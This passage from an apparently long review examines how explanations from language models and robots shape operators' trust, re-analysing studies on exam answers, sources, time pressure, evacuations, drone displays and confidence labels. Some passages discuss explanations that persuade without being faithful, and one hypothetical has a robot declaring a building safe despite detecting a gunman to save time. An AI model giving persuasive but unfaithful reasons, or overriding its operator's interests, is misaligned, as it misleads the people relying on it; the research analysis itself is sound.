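An operator usually sees one explanation at a time, so the separate ratings are the more relevant result. However, participants had nothing to lose by trusting a bad headline, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the supposedly genuine explanations were true without checking. Improving how an explanation reads may not help, since *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that one way of prompting models brought their explanations closer to human reasoning but made them less faithful.

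### The exam-problem experiment

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on high-school graduates who could follow the explanations but probably couldn't check the answers. The participants were given eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. A language model, DeepSeek R1, had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

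The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth group read an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth read arguments for and against it. A different model, given only the problem and R1's answer, wrote these arguments.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" | Correct judgments | *d′* |
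|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

The last column shows discrimination, calculated from the two acceptance rates. The other figures come from Palod and colleagues, who define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

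The paper states that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. However, its figures show that false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, and that every kind of explanation lowered it. A footnote attributes that group's high false trust to participants' limited knowledge, but the study recruited people with limited knowledge for all five groups.

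False trust is also a poor measure of how readily people accept wrong answers. Half the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted all eight would have a false trust of 50%, the same as the average for someone who decided by tossing a coin.

The share of wrong answers that people accepted is a better measure, and it supports the headline claim only slightly. One-sided arguments raised this share from 54% to 58%, but with about 100 wrong answers per group, the true effect could plausibly range from a 10-point fall to an 18-point rise. The reasoning trace didn't raise the share. Both kinds of explanation increased acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, so they seem to have been somewhat informative as well as persuasive.

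Palod and colleagues also conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the reasoning trace made just as many correct judgments as those who saw the two-sided arguments, and their *d′*, which measures this ability, was slightly higher. The differences in *d′* are also uncertain, since each value has a margin of error of about ±0.35.

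The significance tests are inconclusive. Each compares two-sided arguments with one of the other conditions, so none tests whether one-sided arguments or traces differ from no explanation. Two of the twelve tests on people's judgments gave a *p*-value below 0.05. People who read two-sided arguments made more correct judgments than those who saw only the answer (*p* = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than those who read one-sided arguments (*p* = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for running twelve tests. In a simpler comparison that ignores differences between individuals, the plausible range for each effect includes zero.

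The study's best evidence that people judge the explanation comes from asking participants, after each problem, whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. According to counts reconstructed from the published percentages, participants accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they found the reasoning trace helpful, but about 53% and 22% when they didn't. Whether they found the trace helpful therefore made far more difference to their judgment than whether the answer was right. The influence may partly run the other way, because participants rated the explanation after judging the answer, and accepting an answer may have made them view the reasoning more favorably.

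People were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. They most often said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model had reached its answer (83% of the time), although another model had made up that argument afterwards. They said this about the reasoning trace, which R1 had at least produced itself, only 57% of the time.

### Evidence on the other side

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people plans for a simulated robot that carried balls between rooms. The plans came from a conventional planning program, which was always right, and a language model, which was right half the time. People trusted the conventional planner far more. Explanations made no significant difference to their trust in the language model, but the share of plans they judged correctly rose from 76% to 88%.

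That gain is mostly an artefact, because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and stated in each one whether the plan was correct, for example that it was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4. People who got an explanation read this verdict before accepting or rejecting the plan, while those without one decided before learning whether the plan was right. More surprisingly, people who had just read the verdict still misjudged 12% of plans.

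The result for trust doesn't contradict the idea that persuasive explanations mislead people, because these explanations weren't meant to persuade. They pointed out the planner's mistakes, which is no reason to trust it more. Chen and colleagues also let people choose a step from which the model would rewrite its plan. Trust then rose slightly and accuracy fell slightly, which would fit over-trust, but neither change was significant.

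Other evidence against this claim is stronger. In Sharma and colleagues' study, people who rated suggestions one at a time trusted those with and without explanations about equally. Hong and Roth found that their predictors tended to assume a model would repeat its original answer when the question changed. Explanations reduced this tendency, especially when the original answer was wrong. In the scout experiment, stated confidence and sensor readings greatly improved people's ability to tell correct decisions from wrong ones.

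But the scout's explanations often contained signs that the robot was wrong. Such signs are missing from explanations that a model generates to defend its answer.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested whether links to sources provide a similar warning. Each participant saw every combination of right or wrong answer, explanation or no explanation, and sources or no sources.

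| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both, though by 11 points for right answers and less than 5 for wrong ones. This is better evidence of persuasion than the exam study, because it comes from many more people and the researchers registered the analysis in advance.

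When answers came with sources, people accepted more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68% to 77%, undoing most of the reduction from sources alone.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When the answer they were shown was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Careful people may click more, so the links may explain only part of the difference. Even after opening a link, people accepted nearly two thirds of wrong answers. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the sources that language models cite.

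A robot's equivalent of a source is the camera image or sound recording behind its claim. Showing it on screen next to the decision could help operators, since people apparently don't go looking for it.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. So visible contradictions help, but people usually overlooked them or accepted the answer anyway. The contradictions came from only three questions, and people may have been more doubtful about those answers for other reasons.

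Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. It could also highlight conflicts between a robot's report and its sensor data. It would not catch an explanation that is consistent but wrong, and better models will probably write more of those.

### Arguments for and against

In the exam study, people were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments both for and against them. Someone who can't find the flaw in an argument may still notice that the case against it is stronger. But comparing the two sides only helps if the opposing case is weaker when the decision is right.

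In the example that Palod and colleagues print, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer was a list of mistakes that someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, with no claim that R1 had made any of them. A model can write that kind of objection to any answer. If people learn that every answer comes with objections, they may stop reading them.

Whether two-sided arguments are worthwhile also depends on how often the robot is wrong. Suppose a robot makes 100 decisions, 90 of them right, and operators accept right and wrong ones at the rates from the exam study. With two-sided arguments, they would reject about six more right decisions and only one more wrong one than with one-sided arguments. That is worthwhile if rejecting a decision means the searcher spends a minute with protective gear and accepting a wrong one can be fatal, but not if the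 robot sorts parcels. This calculation is only a rough guide because the rates would probably shift as people learned that the robot was usually right.

Steyvers and colleagues propose that a model should sound only as sure as its internal probability warrants. They simulated this by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match that probability. With these responses, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones and estimated the model's accuracy more closely. Their own answers did not become more accurate, because people can recognise that the model is probably wrong without knowing the right answer. Operators often have an advantage, since they can stop the robot or put on the gear without knowing the right decision.

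### Telling people about a system's limits

A simpler remedy is to warn people what the system does badly. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in Britain, who rated an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, everyone saw the system's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that assessment was, and a map of the image areas that influenced it. Before they started, one group saw one confident and one unconfident example and learned that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening an image could change the result a great deal. A comparison group saw neither the examples nor the warning.

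The group that received the warning rated the assessments about 6 points higher out of 100 than the comparison group did, so the warning didn't make people more cautious. Perhaps they gave the system credit for candour, as people may have done with the scout's faulty camera. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration by comparing average ratings with six measures of the system's performance, and the two groups differed significantly on three. Because this method uses averages, it can't show whether people trusted the right assessments more than the wrong ones.

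The researchers emphasise that the cases people happened to see mattered more than what they had learned in the briefing beforehand. The cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well the ratings for individual lesions matched performance, and the briefing for about 3%. That comparison is partly circular, because most of the performance measures depended on which cases people saw, so the match would have varied even if everyone had given identical ratings. In the ratings alone, the cases accounted for about 6% of the variation and the briefing for about 5%.

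The evidence for standard disclaimers is also weak. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found them ineffective among 52 mostly young and well-educated respondents, but did not record whether anyone had read them. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), by contrast, reports that even partial information about an AI system's quality can improve decisions if people can understand and act on it. It recommends placing that information beside the advice rather than in separate documents.

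A general warning that the camera sometimes misses gunmen leaves the searcher to guess whether it has missed one now. A warning about the building being searched would be more useful, as the scout's stated confidence was. Ventura and colleagues' reliability score could have done this, but they showed it to every group, so their experiment could not test whether it helped.

### From written answers to moving robots

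Operators should be harder to fool about anything in plain view, because they can compare a robot's explanation with its actions. Someone standing beside a robot arm can see it reach for the cream cheese while its text describes picking up the soup, whereas someone reading an answer about an integral has little to go on except the text. The participants in Chen and colleagues' study could check a plan by following its steps, and they judged about three quarters of plans correctly with no help. In the exam study, people who believed they knew the solution judged 80% of the bare answers correctly, compared with about 47% for the others.

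People don't always check an explanation, even when they can. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to commonsense questions, which people can usually judge for themselves. Arguments written by language models still shifted the ratings, sometimes in favour of implausible answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found a similar effect in AI models that judged answers about images, but people may use images differently.

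Much of the information a robot bases its decisions on is also hidden from the people working with it. A searcher can't see through a wall or smell every dangerous chemical, and an operator can't feel how firmly a gripper is holding a part. The findings on text answers probably apply most directly to a robot's claims about things people can't check for themselves. They also apply to the reasons it gives, because an operator who watches an arm reject a casting can't tell whether it responded to the crack or the colour.

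The error rates in these experiments were far higher than an operator would normally see. Palod et al., Kim et al. and Chen et al. all made their language models wrong half the time, which gave people good reason to be suspicious. An operator whose robot has been right for a week has less reason to examine its next explanation. A convincing explanation of a wrong decision could therefore well do more harm on the job than in the laboratory.

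A robot's visible movement can also reveal a mistake too late for anyone to prevent harm. The operator may notice the wrong grasp in time to stop the arm, but a driverless car that has misjudged a gap may already be in the gap when the mistake becomes visible. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study spent about a minute on each question, longer than the searcher would need to put on the protective gear.

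## What makes a reason usable in seconds

A searcher who spends a minute working out whether to believe the scout robot has already lost the minute that going in without protective gear would have saved. Checking a robot costs time, so a check pays only if it saves more than it costs:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *t*

Here *p* is the chance that the robot is wrong, *q* is the chance that the check reveals the error, *L* is the loss from the error, and *t* is the loss from the time spent checking.

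Suppose the scout robot reports that a building is dangerous. If the report is wrong, the searcher wastes 60 seconds putting protective gear on and taking it off. If the chance of error is 10% and a check would catch 80% of errors, checking saves an average of 10% × 80% × 60 seconds, or 4.8 seconds. A searcher who needs ten seconds to read the robot's reasons and look through a window would lose less time by putting on the gear without checking.

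A "safe" recommendation justifies a longer check because an error would do more harm. If an injury adds three minutes, as it did for the military students who worked with the scout, the same check is worth 14.4 seconds. If a death counts as an hour, it is worth nearly five minutes. But wearing the gear would delay the searcher by only one minute, so no check is worth more than that.

The formula also assumes that checking never makes a decision worse. Suppose a robot sorts parcels, and the operator loses a minute by either accepting a wrong decision or overturning a right one. If checking also leads the operator to overturn 5% of the robot's right decisions, that loses 2.7 seconds on average and reduces the benefit of checking from 4.8 seconds to 2.1.

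Checking a robot saves less time as the robot improves. If it is wrong 2% of the time and each error wastes 60 seconds, a check is worthwhile only if it takes about one second or less. An operator who accepts everything from such a robot may be using their time sensibly, although they will also accept its rare errors.

A good explanation can change this calculation. A short one makes a check faster, and one that points to something visible makes the check more likely to work. If it is also accurate about the present case, the operator can learn from it that the chance of error is now 40%, which would justify a 19-second check. An explanation that is merely persuasive makes the chance of error seem small, whatever it really is.

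### What time pressure does to reliance

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens. Each alien had symptoms and its own treatment rules, so every patient was a logic puzzle. An AI recommended a medicine and named a symptom that supported it. The recommended medicine was the best one 60% of the time, valid but second-best 20% of the time, and wrong 20% of the time. Some participants saw this advice at once, while others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change.

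In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without a timer or with one that counted down 60 seconds for each alien. People could keep working after it reached zero. In the scores below, a second-best medicine earns half a point, and "bad advice" means any recommendation other than the best one.

| Advice | Clock | Average score | Seconds per alien | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
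| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | n/a |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | n/a |
| Shown at once | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Shown at once | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Shown after a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice immediately accepted significantly more bad advice, but their scores hardly fell. People without advice did much worse when rushed, so relying on the AI was a reasonable way to cope.

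The best time to show the advice depends on how serious mistakes are. At these average speeds, a hurried participant who saw the advice at once would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score nearly 22 points, while one who had to answer first would treat about 22 and score nearly 17. But the faster participant would also accept about seven pieces of bad advice, compared with four for the slower one. Showing the advice at once could therefore work well for sorting parcels but be a terrible choice for entering buildings.

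An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no significant effect. Participants alternated between five-minute shifts with and without the clock, and acceptance of bad advice rose only from 51% to 56%. People who had worked against the clock kept hurrying in the shifts without it, which made the two conditions harder to compare. An operator might also keep hurrying when a quiet shift follows a busy one.

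In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photos showed the same person. After answering, participants saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, without reasons, and could change their answers. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answers on 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look.

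That increase doesn't mean that hurried people trusted the system more. Their first answers were worse, so they disagreed with it more often and had more chances to switch. Hua and colleagues found no significant rise in accepted errors, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so they could easily have missed a rise. Even with the system's help, participants averaged 79% correct and would have scored higher by always agreeing with it.

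Experts also give an AI more weight when they have to hurry. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They saw half of the images with a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred before the time ran out. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, their average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it.

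Time pressure also seemed to slightly weaken experts' tendency to favour advice that matched their own mistaken estimates, although Rosbach and colleagues had expected it to strengthen that tendency. One possible reason is that people in a hurry spend less time comparing advice with what they already believe, so their acceptance depends less on whether the advice fits those beliefs.

The fourth experiment gave a different result. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people judge correctly about 55% of the time without help. Participants answered, received AI advice that was right half the time, and answered again. One group got no explanation, another saw the words that had influenced the AI, and a third read a paragraph by ChatGPT justifying the AI's answer. For a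 third of the reviews, participants earned their 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

In both groups with explanations, the time limit made people less likely to adopt right advice after a wrong first answer, and less likely to keep a right first answer when the advice was wrong. Both drops were largest, and statistically significant, with the ChatGPT paragraphs, which had improved both measures when there was no time limit. A reduced ability to tell right advice from wrong fits these results better than a general rise in reliance. Haduong and Smith think that rushed participants relied heavily on the AI, and one participant admitted doing so, but heavier reliance should also have led people to adopt more of the right advice, and they adopted less.

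The experiments' results may differ because the time limits applied to different parts of the decision. Hua and colleagues limited only the time for looking, which weakened people's own judgment and made them rely more on the system. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier research by Cao and others in which people given less time to reconsider after seeing advice usually relied on it less. The 30-second limit for the hotel reviews seems to have covered the whole task, including reading the explanation. Operators will probably rely on the robot if they barely have time to look, but may not have time to change their minds if they have already decided.

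More time doesn't help if people can't use it to find mistakes. When Haduong and Smith threatened to deduct 80 cents for each wrong answer about whether a hotel review was fake, participants spent 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The penalty justified a longer check, but checking had little chance of working because most people can't recognise fake reviews.

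### Empty reasons in an evacuation

A reason can also change what people do without helping them check anything. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, using a computer simulation of an office. A robot first led each participant to a meeting room, circling some cubicles in a figure of eight on the way. Then an emergency began and a timer counted down. A crowd ran left while the robot pointed right, and the robot's message differed between groups of participants. The numbers of people below are calculated from the published percentages.

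| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 7 of 59 (12%) |
| Would you like to follow me? | 13 of 59 (22%) |
| ... because I am a robot? | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| ... because I am an emergency robot? | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| ... because I know the closest exit? | 26 of 59 (44%) |

"Because I am a robot" is an empty explanation: it has the form of a reason but gives no relevant information. Nayyar and colleagues modelled it on a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and others, in which empty reasons made people more likely to grant a request. In the simulation, twice as many people followed the robot when it gave an empty reason as when it gave no message, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the increase also appeared when the robot asked without giving a reason. The group without a message came from an earlier study, so its participants may have differed in other ways.

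The claim to know the closest exit had a clearer effect, attracting significantly more followers than either silence or the bare request. But the two exits were equally far away, so the most persuasive message gave people no good reason to prefer the robot's exit. They couldn't check the claim because the crowd's exit was out of sight. Since neither exit was better, the experiment measured how well a message persuades, but could not measure how well people tell good advice from bad.

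In a second experiment with 116 people, the robot gave either this 14-word reason or a 64-word message about the emergency, its knowledge of the building and its camera. The long message did not persuade more people to follow the robot (39%, compared with 42% for the short one), and it added about 7.5 seconds to an evacuation that had taken roughly half a minute in the first experiment. The evidence for this delay is weaker than reported, because the published test statistic corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.05, not the printed 0.004.

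The simulation also provides little evidence of how people would behave in real smoke. In the 2016 evacuation experiment, everyone followed a robot that gave no reason, though no crowd was running the other way.

### Short enough to read

An operator in charge of several robots has even less time for each explanation. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) presents a screen designed for people supervising search drones. If a drone detected mist, for example, it flew lower and slower, and a box on the screen showed the cause, the response, and the planned changes in speed and altitude. The researchers showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 students familiar with drones. When several things happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or verify them all.

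Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then changed the design so that a detailed box appeared only if the drone's confidence in its decision was below a set level. Otherwise, the drone's entry on the screen got a coloured border to show that the drone was acting on its own. They also paired each event with the drone's response. They recommend using icons rather than text and leaving out operational details such as flight modes.

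Withholding explanations when a drone is confident saves the operator's attention, but fails if the drone is wrong. In one of the recordings, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. If its confidence had been high, the new screen would have shown only the coloured border, and the operator would have had to spot the ball in the video without help.

### Something the operator can see

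When a decision gets a detailed box, the new design includes the camera frames the drone based it on, so the operator can compare the claim with the evidence without searching the screen. For example, the operator can verify "I am tracking this" at a glance if a picture of a ball appears beside it.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested a more detailed display with 131 students. In each of 200 missions, a student had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Weather and other conditions along the route changed these figures. A decision aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

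For half of the missions, the display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. For the other half, it added bar graphs with the score the Recommender had calculated for each vehicle and symbols for the conditions it had taken into account. If it had overlooked rain on a route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but was missing from the graph. These are the results for students who received no information about the Recommender's confidence:

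| | Weights only | Weights and calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 28% | 27% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.9 | 10.7 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.56 | 4.31 |

Discrimination improved, but only because students accepted more right advice. They did not reject wrong advice more often, even though the evidence against it was on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues cite similar results from other vehicle-control experiments, including one by Tatasciore and Loft, in which greater transparency improved discrimination but also made people more inclined to agree. In another study they cite, greater transparency made discrimination worse.

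These acceptance rates imply that students chose the right vehicle in about 82% of missions with the simple display and 86% or 87% with the calculations. During training, without the Recommender, the same group was right 84% of the time and needed about 14 seconds. The comparison is rough because the training had only 20 missions and came first. Still, it suggests that the Recommender with the simple display mostly saved time, and that adding the calculations made its advice slightly better than none.

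A missing symbol is harder to notice than a wrong one. To catch an oversight, a student had to compare the map with the graph symbol by symbol, under time pressure. Highlighting what the Recommender had overlooked would have helped, but the software could not be expected to list everything it had itself overlooked.

Even when an operator can see that a robot's stated reason is true, the robot's decision may still be wrong. In the alien puzzles, a participant could use the treatment rules to verify that a second-best medicine was valid, but that check did not show that another medicine was better.

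People seem to compare a robot's claims with what is in front of them. In *Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022), 118 students travelled a simulated convoy route with 24 stops. At each stop, they looked at the street scene for about 20 seconds, then read the robot's verdict of "safe" or "threatening" and its reasons. Some scenes contained broken windows, abandoned packages and angry people, and others looked calm. The students' trust in the verdict depended on how well the verdict matched these visible signs of danger.

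Judging a report by whether it fits the visible scene is sensible with a stranger, but it makes a robot's most useful reports seem less credible. A searcher gains little from hearing that a burning street is dangerous. The robot helps most when it detects a chemical in a clean, quiet street, where the scene seems to contradict its report. It could make such a report easier to check by giving the location, such as a particular van, so that the searcher knows where to look or what to avoid.

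The robot gave half of the students physical reasons, such as chemical traces or a weapon-shaped X-ray image. It gave the others inferences about people's intentions, based on signs such as breathing and posture. Students' general attitudes towards robots predicted trust better in the second group, perhaps because people fall back on their opinion of robots when a reason is hard to verify. The students never learned whether the robot was right, so the experiment measured their beliefs rather than the accuracy of their judgments.

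### About this decision

Some explanations apply to every decision a robot makes, and operators can learn them before work begins. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a ship-steering task in which researchers told students beforehand that an aid took the collision rules into account along with safety and efficiency. The students followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, which went against the usual rule of passing behind the other ship. In an earlier study, where the aid ignored the rules, the figure was 48%.

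The comparison is imperfect because both the aid and the instructions had changed. Students also accepted 68% of the aid's incorrect turn recommendations, compared with 72% of its correct ones. Knowing in general which factors the aid used may have reassured them when it broke a rule, but did little to help them spot its mistakes.

An explanation given during the task should therefore concern the decision at hand, but even that may not be enough. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked 126 people to find which of six ships was reacting to their own, either by hunting it or by shadowing it at a steady distance. Participants moved their ship step by step and watched how the others responded. An aid highlighted the most likely suspect. For half of the participants, it added one sentence describing the ship's behaviour and stating how many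 of its recent moves fitted that description, for example 13 of the last 15.

This sentence was short, specific and about something on the screen. It raised average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7 but did not significantly change accuracy. People accepted the aid's wrong suggestions 74% of the time with the sentence and 68% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They apparently read the sentence, because they paused about half a second longer when it first appeared.

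Patton and colleagues suggest that participants already had too much to remember, or that the sentence told them little they couldn't see for themselves. Once people had found the right ship, they identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time. The sentence also had the same weakness as the scout's report from a broken camera. If an innocent ship happened to move in step with the participant's, the aid could highlight it and cite the matching moves, a faithful and specific reason that wouldn't help the participant find the error.

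A more useful sentence might have suggested turning sharply as a test, because a shadowing ship would probably turn too, while a ship on patrol would stay on course. This test would take one or two moves and produce evidence the aid did not yet have.

### When stated confidence helps

Stated confidence greatly improved discrimination in the scout experiments, but other experiments have found no benefit. Tatasciore and colleagues gave about half of their students a label with each recommendation, calling the Recommender "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students learned that these meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. The students used the labels, accepting 36% of wrong advice with the higher label and 26% with the lower one, but they also accepted slightly less right advice with the lower label. Overall, students with labels did no better than students without them.

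The confidence labels could not have helped much. In every 100 missions, the Recommender labeled 50 recommendations "highly confident", and 45 of those were right. It labeled the other 50 "somewhat confident", and 30 of those were right. Someone who accepted every recommendation would be right 75 times, but rejecting the "somewhat confident" ones would reduce that to 65, because most of them were right.

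The labels could still help a student who had already studied the map make a close decision. But in the standard signal detection model, a person with a *d′* of 2, about the students' level, would improve only from about 87% to 89% correct even if they used the labels perfectly.

In the second ship-steering experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, half of the 56 students saw a confidence figure between 65% and 80% with each turn recommendation. The figure changed neither how often they followed the aid nor how safely they steered. The aid was right 59% of the time when the figure was between 65% and 69%, and always right when it was between 75% and 80%. A large difference in reliability therefore appeared as a difference of only a few percentage points, and even the lowest figure didn't justify rejecting the advice without other evidence.

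The scout's confidence was more useful because the searcher could not see inside the building and could always put on the gear. The vehicle operators had plenty of evidence of their own, and their only alternative to the recommended vehicle was usually worse. A confidence figure helps most when it can fall low enough to change what the operator should do, and when the operator can't tell what to do from the scene.

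Low confidence can also lead people to reject good advice. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study of pilots who used an aid for handling aircraft icing. Those who saw its changing confidence were less prone to automation bias, but many of them always disagreed with it when confidence was low, even though it was sometimes right. Always rejecting low-confidence advice is quick, but whether it is wise depends on how often that advice is wrong and how harmful each mistake would be.

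### Understanding against workload

More information can help an operator understand a situation, but it also takes effort to absorb. The information bottleneck, a method from information theory, expresses this balance mathematically. Let *X* be everything the robot could report, *T* the message it gives, and *Y* what the operator needs to know. The best message minimises

*I*(*X*; *T*) − *β* × *I*(*T*; *Y*)

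The symbol *I* stands for mutual information, the number of bits one thing provides about another. The first term measures how much detail the message contains and represents workload. The second measures how much information the message provides about what matters and represents understanding. The number *β* sets how much detail is worth accepting for one more useful bit, so a hurried operator needs a low *β*.

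Suppose the scout has three sensors that each report either "clear" or "suspicious", and all eight combinations are equally likely. The chance of danger is 5% for two of the combinations, 15% for two, 45% for two and 55% for the last two. The searcher only needs to know whether the building is dangerous.

| Message | Detail, *I*(*X*; *T*) | Useful information, *I*(*T*; *Y*) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits |
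| Lower or higher risk | 1 bit | 0.147 bits |
| One of four risk levels | 2 bits | 0.161 bits |
| All three sensor readings | 3 bits | 0.161 bits |

The two-way message gives the searcher 91% of the useful information with a third of the detail. It is the best of these four options when *β* is between about 7 and 71. Silence is better below that range, and the four risk levels are better above it. The full readings are never the best choice, because they reveal no more about the danger than the four levels do.

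The method makes the trade-off precise, but bits are a crude measure of effort. A familiar icon and an awkward sentence can carry the same amount of information but take very different times to read. In the vehicle-control experiment, the more detailed display lowered workload and sped up decisions, probably because the graphs saved students from doing arithmetic in their heads.

The formula also doesn't account for what the operator can already see. The sentence about the shadowing ship contained plenty of information about the ship's behaviour, but most of it was already on the screen. A better formula would count only what the message adds to what the operator can see.

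Finally, someone has to choose *Y*, and people who work with the same robot need to know different things. The searcher had no use for the full readings, but they could show a technician which sensor's readings keep conflicting with the others.

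## Explanations after a robot fails or refuses

An explanation given after a robot fails comes too late for the decision it concerns, but it can help the operator with later ones. Suppose the scout robot declares a building safe, and the searcher goes in without protective gear and comes under fire. The searcher has more buildings to enter, and what to do there depends on why the robot was wrong. If its camera missed the gunman, the searcher should doubt its next report of an empty room. If the robot detected a possible gunman but declared the building safe anyway to save a minute, the camera is fine, and the searcher should be wary of the robot's decisions the next time the team is behind schedule.

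A robot's lack of ability and its choice to act against the searcher's wishes look identical from inside the building, but the choice casts doubt on what researchers call benevolence and integrity. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes benevolence as acting selflessly, without a motive of one's own, and integrity as honesty and keeping to a set of principles. Esterwood and Robert (2022) noted that nobody in the field had explicitly studied lapses of benevolence by robots. They suggested that these might include ignoring feedback or undermining one teammate to serve another.

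### A robot that declines to help

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, studied a robot's refusal to help in a firefighting game. Each of 38 players searched a burning building with a robot, which they needed to put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the player called for help and the robot declined because it was helping someone else evacuate, out of the player's sight. Half of the players read only "I'm busy." The others read that the robot couldn't come right now because it had to help someone leave the building first. In both cases the robot came back after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same.

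The game asked players several times how much they trusted the robot, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Stated reason | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

Giving players the reason for the refusal did almost nothing to reduce the initial loss of trust, but by the end trust was significantly higher among players who had received it. Both groups saw the same successes after the refusal, so a model that only counts successes and failures would predict the same recovery for both. Webb and colleagues suggest that players reacted emotionally at first and made a more considered judgment later. Players who knew the reason could also treat the refusal as an exception and the robot's later help as its typical behavior.

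A longer questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, gives a weaker result. Average trust fell by 6.4 points out of 100 when players were given no reason and by 5.8 points when they were given one. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size.

The stated reason was true, but players couldn't check it, so the study can't show that an invented evacuee would have worked less well. It also can't show that the reason improved anyone's decisions, because players had to use the robot for the shared fires whether they trusted it or not. The two messages also differed in more than the reason. "I'm busy" is curt, while the word "first" in the longer message implies that the robot will come back, which is probably what a player facing a fire most wants to know.

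### Errors and choices

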